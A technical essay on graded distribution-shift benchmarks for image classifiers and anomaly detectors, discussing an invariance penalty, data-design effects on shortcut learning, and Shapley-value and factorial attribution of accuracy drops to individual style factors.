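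The low starting scores make all this worse. None of the detectors exceeds 0.76 at e0, which leaves about a quarter of the scale in which to measure the decline over four changes. Carvalho and colleagues don't name the two classes they chose, but telling them apart was evidently hard for these detectors even in familiar styles. A more distinct pair would raise the starting scores and let a builder follow the decline further. But if the pair is too easy to tell apart, a detector may keep a near-perfect ranking through changes that have harmed its representations.

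### A penalty on differences between environments

Carvalho and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They argue that a good representation for anomaly detection must keep the information that separates normal from abnormal and drop whatever depends on the environment. They illustrate this with points with three coordinates. A point is normal if its first two coordinates are equal, and the third coordinate records the environment. An encoder that keeps only the first coordinate is unaffected by the environment, but it can't distinguish the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). An encoder that keeps all three can distinguish them, but its output changes with the environment. They want an encoder that keeps only the first two coordinates.

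Existing detectors already try to preserve information, so Carvalho and colleagues add a term that pushes against dependence on the environment. It compares the representations of normal training images from each pair of environments and penalises the network when their distributions differ:

Ω = Σ MMD( p(Z | W = 0, E = e), p(Z | W = 0, E = e′) ), summed over all pairs of different environments e and e′

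Z is the representation, E is the environment, and W = 0 means the image is normal. Training minimises the network's usual loss plus Ω multiplied by a weight.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 when two representations are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The MMD is usually given in squared form, which is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

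Suppose each representation is a single number and the similarity between two representations is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). Two red coats have representations 0 and 1, and two green coats have 3 and 4. The average similarity within each pair, counting each coat's similarity to itself, is 0.803. The average similarity between red and green coats is 0.039. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.53. If training moves the green coats to 1 and 2, the squared MMD falls to 0.43. If it moves them to 0 and 1, the squared MMD is zero, and the red and green coats can no longer be told apart by their representations.

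The penalty covers only normal images because the training set has no others. Carvalho and colleagues therefore call it partial, and they conjecture that it is enough when being an anomaly does not affect an image's style. For example, if anomalies came in the same colours as normal images, a network that learned to ignore colour in normal images would probably ignore it in anomalies too. This would be less likely in a factory where faulty parts also discolour.

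On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised every detector's score at e4:

| Detector | e0, without penalty | e0, with penalty | e4, without penalty | e4, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.516 | 0.546 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.737 | 0.740 | 0.543 | 0.564 |
| MeanShift | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.643 | 0.703 |
| CSI | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| Red PANDA | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.642 |

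MeanShift benefits most. Its score with all four changes applied rises from 0.643 to 0.703, well beyond the variation between runs, and its total drop from e0 to e4 shrinks from 0.108 to 0.061. STFPM's rise from 0.516 to 0.546 also exceeds the variation between runs and nearly triples its margin above chance, but the detector is still close to useless.

Carvalho and colleagues report "marked increased robustness" for all the models they regularised. The Fashion-MNIST results support this for MeanShift and CSI, but the evidence is weaker for the rest. In the appendix, they say the improvement holds for every model in every shifted environment. Red PANDA after the hue change is an exception, scoring 0.693 without the penalty and 0.690 with it, although a difference that small is well within the noise. Red PANDA already uses labels for the style factors, so it may have had less to gain from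 a second method with the same purpose.

The researchers were surprised that the penalty also tended to raise scores in familiar conditions. On Fashion-MNIST, however, it raised them for only two of five detectors, and one of those gains, Reverse Distillation's 0.003, is negligible. The other three detectors lost between 0.010 and 0.019 at e0.

Carvalho and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 100 and found that performance first rose and then fell as the weight increased. A very heavy penalty can make the network give every image the same representation, which brings the MMD to zero but destroys all the information. They show this with MeanShift on the digits 4 and 9 with three background colours. At a weight of 5, the representations of different colours overlap while the digits stay separate, and at 150 the digits overlap too. The best weight on Fashion-MNIST ranged from 0.1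 for STFPM to 10 for MeanShift. The appendix lists these best weights but not the data used to choose them. If they were chosen using the shifted test environments, the table somewhat overstates the gains.

The penalty also requires a record of which environment each training image came from. A generator can record this with no extra work, but in practice environment labels are often missing. Carvalho and colleagues compared the penalty with another approach that uses environment information, in which the network first learns to ignore style on a separate task with its own labels. They report that every detector did much worse after this preliminary training than in its ordinary form.

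Other groups have pursued the same aim in different ways. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift*, narrow the gap between familiar and shifted normal images both during training and when the detector is in use. Smeu (2025), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style Conscious Feature Ranking*, identifies the features that depend most on the environment and removes them step by step, which improved results by up to 8%. The same work introduces COCOShift, a synthetic benchmark for this task. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Filter or Compensate*, observe that detectors that excel on familiar data perform much worse once the data changes, so they also look for representations that stay the same under a shift.

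### The duplicated MNIST table

In the preprint of the 2023 paper, the appendix table headed as the MNIST results contains the numbers from another experiment. They are identical to the results for detectors trained on tissue images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, the cancer data set that Carvalho and colleagues used for their real-world test. For example, STFPM has 0.850, 0.883, 0.815, 0.753 and 0.745 in both tables, with the same margins of error.

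Two details confirm that the hospital table is the original. First, the supposed MNIST table includes scores for CFA, a sixth detector, although Carvalho and colleagues report elsewhere in the appendix that they could not get CFA to work on the *DiagViB-6* images despite trying many settings. Second, four of the six detectors without the penalty appear to improve when the hue changes, if we count Reverse Distillation's 0.031 and MeanShift's 0.010 as real gains alongside CFA's 0.064 and STFPM's 0.033. Such improvements would be odd for a covariate shift, but they make sense for the hospitals, because the detectors had trained on both hospitals in the first two columns.

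So no number in that table can be used as an MNIST score. The remaining evidence is the plots, from which Carvalho and colleagues conclude that performance falls as changes accumulate, and a remark in the appendix that some models' performance does not fall further at e4. The Fashion-MNIST table has no such case, so the exceptions must come from MNIST or from other penalty weights. If they are real, they could be due to a convolutional network's partial tolerance of changes in position or to a floor effect.

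The remark may also be based on the wrong data. In the hospital results, four of the six detectors without the penalty score higher in the last column than in the one before, CFA by as much as 0.136. If the MNIST plots, like the table, mistakenly contain the hospital numbers, the remark would describe the hospital results. The remark is therefore weak evidence about position.

### A 2025 reuse with digits 4 and 9

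*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) also uses *DiagViB-6* images, to test novelty detection, its term for anomaly detection. The digit 4 is normal and the digit 9 is novel, which makes the task hard because the two look alike in many people's handwriting. The paper does the same with Fashion-MNIST, where class 4 is coats and class 9 is ankle boots. The familiar data come from two environments and the shifted data from five others.

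Their own detector creates anomalies during training. It first estimates which part of a normal image matters most by finding the pixels that a pre-trained network relies on both before and after a light alteration, such as a change of colour. It then distorts a region around that part, covering 20% to 50% of the image. The distorted image keeps its normal style but has damaged content, so a network must use content to tell it from a normal one. A student network is trained to match a teacher network on normal images and to differ from it on damaged ones, and the difference between the two networks serves as the anomaly score.

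The table gives AUROCs for that detector and five of the ten it competed with. GNL is the method of Cao and colleagues.

| Detector | MNIST, familiar | MNIST, shifted | Fashion-MNIST, familiar | Fashion-MNIST, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.898 | 0.723 | 0.874 | 0.745 |
| MeanShift | 0.849 | 0.585 | 0.908 | 0.550 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.770 | 0.533 | 0.782 | 0.640 |
| GNL | 0.659 | 0.650 | 0.755 | 0.641 |
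| Red PANDA | 0.831 | 0.768 | 0.852 | 0.710 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues' detector | 0.931 | 0.738 | 0.921 | 0.787 |

The new detector has the best shifted score on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, Red PANDA scores 0.030 higher, helped by environment labels that the new detector doesn't use. GNL has the smallest drop in the table, losing only 0.009 on the shifted digits, but it scores just 0.659 on the familiar ones. A poor detector can also have a small drop, so a tester should report the shifted score alongside the drop.

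Much of the new detector's advantage on the digits is in familiar conditions. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed the manufactured anomalies and the parts of the training that depend on them, the familiar score fell from 0.931 to 0.738, while the shifted score fell less, from 0.738 to 0.682. Larger or newer networks made little difference to the shifted score on the digits, which stayed between 0.719 and 0.752 across six networks used as teacher and student, including a vision transformer.

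The researchers merged the five shifted environments into one score, which hides the effect of each added change that a cumulative series is meant to show. MeanShift's fall from 0.908 to 0.550 on Fashion-MNIST could come from a very poor result in one environment or from weaker results in all five, and the cause could be hue or position.

Merging the environments may also change what AUROC measures. Suppose two normal images score 1 and 3 in one environment and two anomalies score 5 and 9, while in a second environment every score is 10 higher. The AUROC within each environment is 1. If the tester pools the images, the normal ones from the second environment, at 11 and 13, outrank both anomalies from the first, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Mirzaei and colleagues describe the five environments as a single shifted data set, which suggests pooling, though they don't say so. Pooling is arguably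 closer to real use, where images from different conditions arrive mixed and are judged by the same threshold. But the resulting scores can't be compared with those that Carvalho and colleagues computed one environment at a time.

The two sets of results also differ on which detectors are robust. In 2023, MeanShift without the penalty had the best Fashion-MNIST score of all five detectors in every shifted environment, and CSI was second from last at e4. In 2025, MeanShift came second from last among eleven detectors on shifted Fashion-MNIST, and CSI came second. The classes, the factor settings and possibly the pooling differed, so the results don't show which of these reversed the order. A detector's rank on a graded benchmark can therefore change when the benchmark is rebuilt with the same generator.

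The 2025 paper also contradicts itself about whether the training data included shifted images. In the appendix on data sets, Mirzaei and colleagues write that for every data set they added normal images from the shifted data to the training set, equal to 5% of its size. In the main text, they state that the main results involve no shifted training images, and they present 5%, 10% and 20% as separate experiments. For a data set of birds on land and water backgrounds, they count 3,420 training images with the usual background and 180 with the shifted one, exactly 5% of the total, which fits the appendix. But for three other data sets they publish separate results at 5% that differ from the main ones, which fits the main text. On street scenes, their detector scores 0.842 on shifted data in the main results and 0.798 with 5% added.

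Including even a few shifted images in training would change what the benchmark tests. Without them, a detector has to handle styles that were absent from its training data. If 5% of the training images are shifted, it can learn directly that 4s in the new styles are normal, so the benchmark measures how well it learns from rare examples. The five shifted environments, which Mirzaei and colleagues call previously unseen, would then no longer be unseen. The weighting correction for covariate shift, which requires such images, would also become possible in principle.

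The separate experiments measured how much such exposure can help. In the street scenes, the training images are photographs and the shifted ones come from a video game. Raising the share of shifted images from 5% to 20% increased MeanShift's score on shifted images from 0.591 to 0.751, and the new detector's from 0.798 to 0.893. MeanShift's gain of 0.160 is more than twice the largest gain from the invariance penalty in the Fashion-MNIST series. Mirzaei and colleagues published no such breakdown for the digits, so a reader can't tell how much of the detector's 0.738 on shifted 4s and 9s depends on having seen shifted 4s before.

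## Why the training data decides which change breaks a model

Whether a change in hue breaks a model depends on both the model and its training data. The detector STFPM lost nearly all its skill at the hue step, the first in the Fashion-MNIST series, but it had trained on only two environments. The same method might pass that step after training on coats in many colours. The clearest evidence is in *DiagViB-6*, where Eulig and colleagues kept the networks and the number of training images the same and changed only which values of the factors appeared together in training.

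### Five ways to fill a 3 by 3 grid

In each experiment, a network learns to predict the class of one factor, such as shape, while the researchers control how strongly a second factor, such as hue, correlates with it. The other four factors vary freely. Predicting shape when the two are correlated is a different task from predicting hue, so the six factors give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs.

Each factor has three classes, as in the earlier check of the generator, so each pair of factors forms a grid with nine cells. For each pair, the researchers again used 43,740 training images and five random picks of classes, and tested on 10,000 images. The validation images have the same pairings as the training images, so choosing the network with the best validation score does not favour one that avoids shortcuts.

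The designs differ in which cells of the grid the training images fill. With the digits 2, 3 and 4 in red, green and blue, they could look like this:

| Design | Pairings in training | Pairings in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | all nine, equally often | all nine |
| Perfect correlation | blue 2, red 4, green 3 | pairings absent from training |
| Added combinations | the same three, plus one, two or three others | pairings absent from training |
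| Rare violations | the same three in 95, 90 or 80% of images, other pairings in the rest | the rare pairings |
| Mixed | blue 2 only, but 3 and 4 each in red and green | pairings absent from training, such as red 2 |

When shape and hue are perfectly correlated, a network can fit the training images equally well by using either one. The test images pair each hue with a different shape, so a network that relies on hue will call a red 2 a 4. Its accuracy will be 0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing.

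The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent. Each cell gives the average over the five factors that could accompany the target, with the minimum in brackets.

| Factor to name | Perfect correlation | 1 added | 2 added | 3 added | 5% violations | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 (99) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Hue | 74 (0) | 83 (29) | 89 (53) | 95 (81) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
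| Lightness | 57 (31) | 71 (49) | 76 (51) | 86 (65) | 93 (85) | 96 (95) | 98 (97) |
| Scale | 33 (0) | 47 (6) | 59 (21) | 62 (22) | 93 (89) | 96 (95) | 95 (84) |
| Shape | 41 (0) | 51 (2) | 64 (4) | 76 (28) | 99 (98) | 99 (99) | 99 (99) |
| Texture | 2 (0) | 8 (0) | 17 (0) | 19 (1) | 39 (35) | 47 (41) | 54 (51) |

### Which factor wins under perfect correlation

ResNet-18 averaged 100% when its task was to name the position and 2% when its task was to name the texture, because it learned position in both cases. If each position comes with exactly one texture in the training images, the two tasks are the same except for the names of the answers, and nothing in the images indicates which task the researchers meant. The 100% score therefore doesn't mean that ResNet-18 resists shortcuts when its task is to name the position.

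Eulig and colleagues found that the two accuracies in such a pair nearly always add up to about 100%. The exception was lightness and position, where they suspect the network learned some of both. The average over all six factors therefore has to be near 50%, and for ResNet-18 it is 51%. Automatic Shortcut Removal, which is designed to counter shortcuts, did better than ResNet-18 on shape (60% against 41%) and scale (51% against 33%) but worse on hue (27% against 74%), and its overall average was 48%. When two factors always go together, a training method can change which one the network uses, but it can't determine which one is right.

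Pre-training can also change which feature a model relies on. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 100% on position and 72% on hue. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaged 68% on position and 85% on hue, and it often used hue when its task was to name the position. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains little explicit information about location, so features learned from it are partly insensitive to where an object is. The comparison is imperfect because only the last layer of the pre-trained network learned from the digits. Still, if both networks learned digits whose shape, hue and position always went together, the one trained from scratch would probably fail mainly when position changed, and the pre-trained one would probably lose more accuracy when hue changed.

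### Rare exceptions help more than new combinations

When hue was perfectly correlated with shape in the training data, ResNet-18 classified the shape correctly in 0% of test images. Accuracy rose to 98% when 5% of the training images broke the correlation. Adding new combinations was much less effective. When hue was correlated with scale, accuracy on scale rose from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53% as the researchers added one, two and three combinations. When 5% of the training images broke the correlation instead, accuracy on scale averaged at least 89%, whichever factor was correlated with it.

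The amount of contrary evidence can't explain this. If all six combinations are equally common, half of the training images break the original pairing after three additions, compared with one in twenty in the design with rare violations. But the rare violations include the pairings that appear in the test, while the added combinations leave those pairings out of training. About 2,190 training images show the tested pairings in the rare-violation design, which was enough for every factor except texture. The weighting correction for covariate shift could therefore work for the rare pairings but not for the absent ones.

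This makes direct comparisons of the two designs somewhat unfair, since only the added combinations test whether a network can handle a pairing it was not trained on. It also means that a tester who finds that a new hue does not break the model should check whether a few stray images in that hue got into the training set.

In the mixed design, one class never varies. Eulig and colleagues give the example of school buses that are always yellow, while other cars come in any colour but yellow. They hoped that a network would learn from the other cars that colour is irrelevant to shape, and then recognise a red bus, but this barely happened. Compared with perfect correlation, ResNet-18's accuracy on the class that never varied rose by 27 points for lightness, with a standard deviation of 21, and changed by between −1 and 2 points for the other factors. (Accuracy for position was already 100%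 and could not rise.) The other eight models did little better. The rule "yellow means bus, otherwise go by shape" fits all the training images, so training did not correct a network that used it.

A graded benchmark with many classes can mislead if it reports only overall accuracy. The training set may contain many hues overall but show one class always in the same hue, and a change of hue could then cause the model to fail only on that class.

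### The average and minimum scores

*DiagViB-6* summarises the 30 pairs with two scores per factor. Let acc(i, j) be the accuracy on factor i when factor j went with it in training:

Average score of i = mean of acc(i, j) over the five other factors j

Minimum score of i = lowest acc(i, j) among the five other factors j

The researchers calculate each score for every random pick of classes and then average it over the five picks.

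An average accuracy can hide a complete failure. Under perfect correlation, hue has an average accuracy of 74% and a minimum of 0%, so the other four accuracies must average about 92%. One accompanying factor ruins the result and the rest do little harm, which a reader couldn't tell from the 74% alone.

The minimum score doesn't show how widespread the failure is. Hue and scale both have a minimum of 0%, but scale's average is only 33%. The minimum also doesn't identify the factor responsible, which can differ between picks of classes. If accuracy is 0% with position and 100% with texture in one pick, and the reverse in another, the minimum is 0% even though accuracy with each factor averages 50%.

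The minimum is also more sensitive to a single bad run. For the scale factor, it falls from 95% to 84% as violations rise from 10% to 20% of the images. That drop would be odd if more variation helped, but the standard error also grows from 1 to 11 points, so one failed run probably caused it.

Both scores need to be compared with a baseline without correlation. Texture reached only 62% even when it was uncorrelated with other factors, so at 54%, with 20% of examples violating the correlation, it had recovered most of the way to that baseline. Both scores also depend on which other factors the benchmark includes, since adding a harmless factor would raise the average without any change in the network.

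### What this means for a graded test

Benchmarks should publish the training distribution of every tested factor, including a table of how often the values of different factors occur together and with each label. The frequency of each value alone is not enough, because each hue makes up a third of the images under both perfect correlation and no correlation, yet ResNet-18 fails in one case and succeeds in the other. The table would also show whether a given environment tests an unfamiliar pairing of familiar values or a hue that is missing from training. The DiagViB-6 studies cover unfamiliar pairings, so they apply to missing hues only by analogy.

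**Augmentation counts as training data.** Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, for example with random colours. Training on random colours already covers the hue change in e1, so a steady score there shows that the augmentation worked, not that the detector can handle an unfamiliar change. Texture then becomes the first real shift in the series. If the random hue changes only go up to 30°, however, a change of 60° is still outside the training data.

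Training on changes that merely resemble the test change can also make a model more robust to it. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that the perceptual similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions, such as blur or noise, strongly predicts the error on those corruptions. Similar augmentations can help even if they make up only a small fraction of the training images. Leaving the exact test change out of the augmentations, which was common practice, is therefore a weak safeguard against training on something close to the test.

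*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested a large model, pre-trained on two billion web images, on six artificial distortions before and after training it further on images with the same distortions. The model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on images rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images broken into bent vertical lines. Its accuracy on undistorted images barely changed. The architecture and the test were the same before and after, so failure on mosaics can't be a fixed property of that architecture.

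Eulig and colleagues point out that augmentation teaches a network to ignore a factor it may need for another task. They would prefer a network that represents hue and shape separately, so that it can read a 7 in any colour and still report the colour. A graded benchmark that scores only the digit does not distinguish the two kinds of network.

A benchmark report should say how its training environments differ. Carvalho and colleagues trained their detectors on two environments that differ in every factor, so the factors are perfectly correlated. If one environment is red with bricks and the other green with wood, hue and texture both vary in the training images, but never independently. Five style factors with two values each give 32 possible combinations, and the training images include only two. A detector could learn these as two separate kinds of normal image and treat a red coat with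 a wood texture as neither.

If the two training environments differed only in hue, the detector could learn to ignore that change in hue but would have no evidence that texture can vary. Its performance would probably drop less at e1 and more at e2. A reader could learn little about the detector from either break without knowing which pair of environments it had trained on. In the first case, adding a third environment, red with wood, would separate hue from texture with little extra work.

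### Whether the pattern holds for large pre-trained models

The *DiagViB-6* networks date from 2021 and are small. Later work has mostly found the same dependence on training data, though it is weaker in large models.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, extended the grid to n values per factor, with each value seen in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 1, the factors are perfectly correlated. With n = 3 and k = 2, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored close to 100% on familiar pairings, but on unseen pairings its accuracy on coloured MNIST digits fell by about 78%. As in 2021, accuracy fell far less for some factors than for others in the same images. Replacing the network with a vision transformer didn't help.

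Adding more images of the same kind did not solve the problem either. With one combination per value, accuracy on unseen pairings stayed 60 to 80% lower even after the researchers quadrupled the training set. But when training included more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the data sets.

They explain this through the structure of a network's representations. Suppose the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. Then a network that has seen three corners of a rectangle in the grid can work out the fourth:

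red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this additive structure and some conditions on the vectors, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. The same reasoning helps explain the failure in the mixed design. A yellow bus shares neither its colour nor its shape with any other training image, so there is nothing to subtract, and even an ideal additive network could not separate "yellow" from "bus" this way. Eulig and colleagues may therefore have expected too much of models trained on the mixed design.

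Large pre-trained models partly have this additive structure. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, and DINO, which learned from images without labels. Both did better on unseen combinations than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but neither was reliable, and both improved when the small classifier on top was trained on more combinations. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, scale and orientation, so the factor that breaks a model still depends on how it was trained. In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found that models with more of this structure also do better on unseen combinations.

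A more direct test compares a model's errors with its pre-training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words occur together in the 400 million captions used to train a public version of CLIP. They divided this by the frequency expected if the words were unrelated, so that rare words would not distort the result. Then they generated 200,000 images, each showing a target object with a second object, in pairs that ranged from usual to unusual. CLIP named the target correctly 14 percentage points more often for the most usual 5% of pairs than for the least usual 5%. A CLIP model many times larger only reduced the gap from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Part of the gap could come from the image generator, which may also draw unusual pairs less clearly, although Qu and Xie found its pictures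 realistic. The gap was 10 points when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs.

This is a much smaller effect than the collapse from 100% to 0% in a perfectly correlated grid. Two things are rarely perfectly correlated in web data, so large models are closer to the case of rare violations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP did consistently well on the paper's test sets of real images, whatever the size of the model, but its performance still followed the frequencies in the pre-training data. Exposure clearly isn't the only thing that matters, since Li and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on distortions the models had probably never seen.

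A model's training domain also affects which cues it relies on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much performance fell. Models trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture. The same series of changes in hue, texture, lightness and position would probably break the three kinds of model at different points, and it would be wrong to attribute the differences to architecture alone.

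It is less clear whether further training can remove such dependence in general. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, the gap on new pasted photographs shrank from 10 points to 1, but the link between accuracy and word pairs hardly changed on the fully generated images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a broader improvement in large models that answer questions about images. Training on synthetic examples helped with misleading patterns absent from those examples, but somewhat lowered overall performance. I would give more weight to Qu and Xie's narrower result when reading a graded test, because a team that has trained a model on pasted objects or changed hues can easily show an improvement on that same change.

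## Separating the effect of each factor from the order of the changes

Each drop in a cumulative series depends on the changes made before it. Carvalho and colleagues changed their factors in only one order, so their step-by-step drops can't be read as the separate effects of hue, texture, lightness and position.

Suppose a classifier has these accuracies:

| Environment | Accuracy | Drop from the reference |
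|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | – |
| New hue | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| New texture | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| New hue and new texture | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A tester who changes hue first attributes a drop of 0.20 to hue and 0.20 to texture, and would conclude that the two matter equally. One who changes texture first attributes 0.05 to texture and 0.35 to hue, seven times as much. Both measured correctly, but the order of the changes affects how the drop is divided among the factors. The total drop is 0.40 in both orders, so a comparison of two models in the last environment doesn't depend on the order.

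### Interactions

If the two effects simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.65. It is 0.50, which is 0.15 worse. This difference is the interaction. With d for the drop from the reference:

interaction = d(hue, texture) − d(hue) − d(texture) = 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

When two factors are changed one after the other, the first change shows only that factor's own effect, while the second shows its factor's own effect plus the whole interaction. This is why the drop in performance attributed to hue is 0.20 in one order and 0.35 in the other.

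Two changes interact positively when together they reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. This would happen if a familiar hue helped a classifier cope with an unfamiliar texture. The interaction is negative when the combined reduction is smaller than that sum, as a floor effect can cause.

Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale. Suppose hue alone and texture alone each lower accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60, and both together lower it to 0.40. Adding the two drops predicts 0.30, so on an additive scale the changes interact, doing less harm together than expected. There is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, because each change alone leaves two thirds of the accuracy, and two thirds of two thirds of 0.90 is 0.40. In the first example, the multiplicative prediction is 0.66, so that interaction remains on either scale.

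Interactions are also harder to measure than drops, because an interaction compares four scores rather than two. If each score has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.014 for a drop and 0.02 for an interaction. Rendering the same handwritten digits in every environment should reduce both standard errors.

### Averaging over the orders

One way to remove the dependence on order is to average each factor's effect over every possible order. The average is (0.20 + 0.35)/2 = 0.275 for hue and (0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125 for texture. These averages are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies them to changes in a model's performance, treating the parts of the data distribution that can shift as the players.

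For n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ d(S ∪ {i}) − d(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The left bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The right bracket is the extra drop from changing i after the factors in S have changed.

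With four factors, each factor has eight such sets, which are the subsets of the other three factors. For texture, the empty set and the set of all three other factors each have weight 1/4, while the three single-factor sets and the three pairs each have weight 1/12. A cumulative series measures one of the eight differences per factor. At its texture step, it measures the difference for S = {hue}, which has weight 1/12.

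Shapley values always add up to the total drop. A factor that makes no difference in any combination gets zero, and one that raises the score gets a negative value. Swapping the reference and the fully shifted environment only reverses the signs.

When both changes are present, making the classifier ignore hue would raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.85 if it altered nothing else. This gain of 0.35 is larger than hue's Shapley value of 0.275, so the Shapley value should not be read as the gain from that repair. Shapley values also don't show the interaction between hue and texture, since a classifier that lost 0.275 to hue and 0.125 to texture in either order would have the same values. A report should therefore give the interaction as well.

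A factor that adds no error by itself can still be assigned a large share of the total increase. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where a model predicts y as φx, where φ is now the model's slope, while the true relation is y = θx plus noise. If the model matches the true relation in training, with φ = θ = 1, shifting the mean of x from 1 to 3 leaves the squared error unchanged, because the slope is correct for every x. If x has a variance of 1, raising θ alone from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the error. Both shifts together add 10, because the wrong slope produces larger errors at larger values of x. The Shapley value of the shift in x is 4 out of 10, although this covariate shift alone adds no error.

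### Attribution without a generator

Zhang and colleagues needed to estimate a model's performance in environments that nobody had collected, such as one with a new hospital's images but the old relation between image and label. They did this by reweighting existing data, much like the standard correction for covariate shift. Neither method works for cases missing from the existing data, so a training set of only red digits would give no estimate for blue ones. Reweighting this way also requires users to know which variables influence which. With a generator, a tester can render the missing environment and measure the score.

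In one trial, Zhang and colleagues removed some older patients from Midwestern hospital data, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested it on Southern hospitals. They therefore knew that age had shifted. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age. After they added older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The two percentages measure different things, but the attribution had identified a shift that was useful to correct.

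On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the method attributed most of the performance loss between hospitals to differences in the images and little to differences in the relation between image and label. However, it treated the images as a single factor, so the result doesn't separate the effects of individual image properties.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* for models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. When the annotator changed, the researchers attributed a 7.4% drop in overlap with the expert outlines to annotation and a 1.6% drop to image acquisition. When the centre changed, they attributed 6.5% to acquisition and 2.6% to annotation. The spread around each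 figure was larger than the figure. The researchers suspect that the 1.6% arose because the annotators had outlined different cases. They recommend checking such attributions on synthetic data where the true causes are known, which a graded benchmark could supply.

### Designs for four factors

For hue, texture, lightness and position, each with one reference value and one new value, a tester can choose among these designs:

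| Design | Shifted environments | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-factor shifts | 4 | what each change costs alone | how the changes combine |
| One cumulative series | 4 | the total drop, and where the score falls in this order | what the later changes cost alone |
| Half of all combinations | 7 | each factor's average effect, if interactions of three or more factors are negligible | which pairs interact |
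| All combinations | 15 | every interaction | results for other values of the factors |
| All 24 orders | the same 15 | the Shapley values | results for other values of the factors |

The last two designs use the same images. There are 2⁴ = 16 environments, including the reference, and the 24 orders are different paths through them. A tester who has the 16 scores can calculate the Shapley values without generating more images. Since the model needs no retraining, anyone with a generator and only four factors should usually test it in all 16 environments.

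The number of combinations doubles with every factor, so eight factors need 256. Physical tests can be too expensive even with four. Engineers then use fractional designs, which run only a carefully chosen part of the combinations. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment that tests four factors in eight runs. For the four visual factors, the same design can use the reference, the six environments with exactly two changes, and the one with all four. The estimate for hue is the average drop in the four environments with the new hue minus the average drop in the four with the old one. If no more than two factors interact at a time, this estimate equals hue's Shapley value.

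However, the eight scores give only the sum of the hue–texture and lightness–position interactions, not each interaction separately. The same is true of hue–lightness and texture–position, and of hue–position and texture–lightness. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, calls this a resolution IV design, meaning that the effects of single factors are not mixed with two-factor interactions, but the two-factor interactions are mixed with one another.

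Fractional designs assume that single factors and simple interactions usually matter most and that complicated interactions matter little, which ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls the sparsity of effects. Floor effects can violate this assumption. Suppose a new hue, texture or lightness alone reduces a detector to chance, a drop of 0.40, while position has no effect. In the eight-run design, the drop is 0.40 in all four environments with a new position. In the four with the old position, it is 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, or 0.30 on average. The design therefore wrongly attributes a drop of 0.10 to position. A fractional design is enough to pick out the important factors from a long list if the scores stay well away from the floor, but it isn't enough to explain why a particular combination fails.

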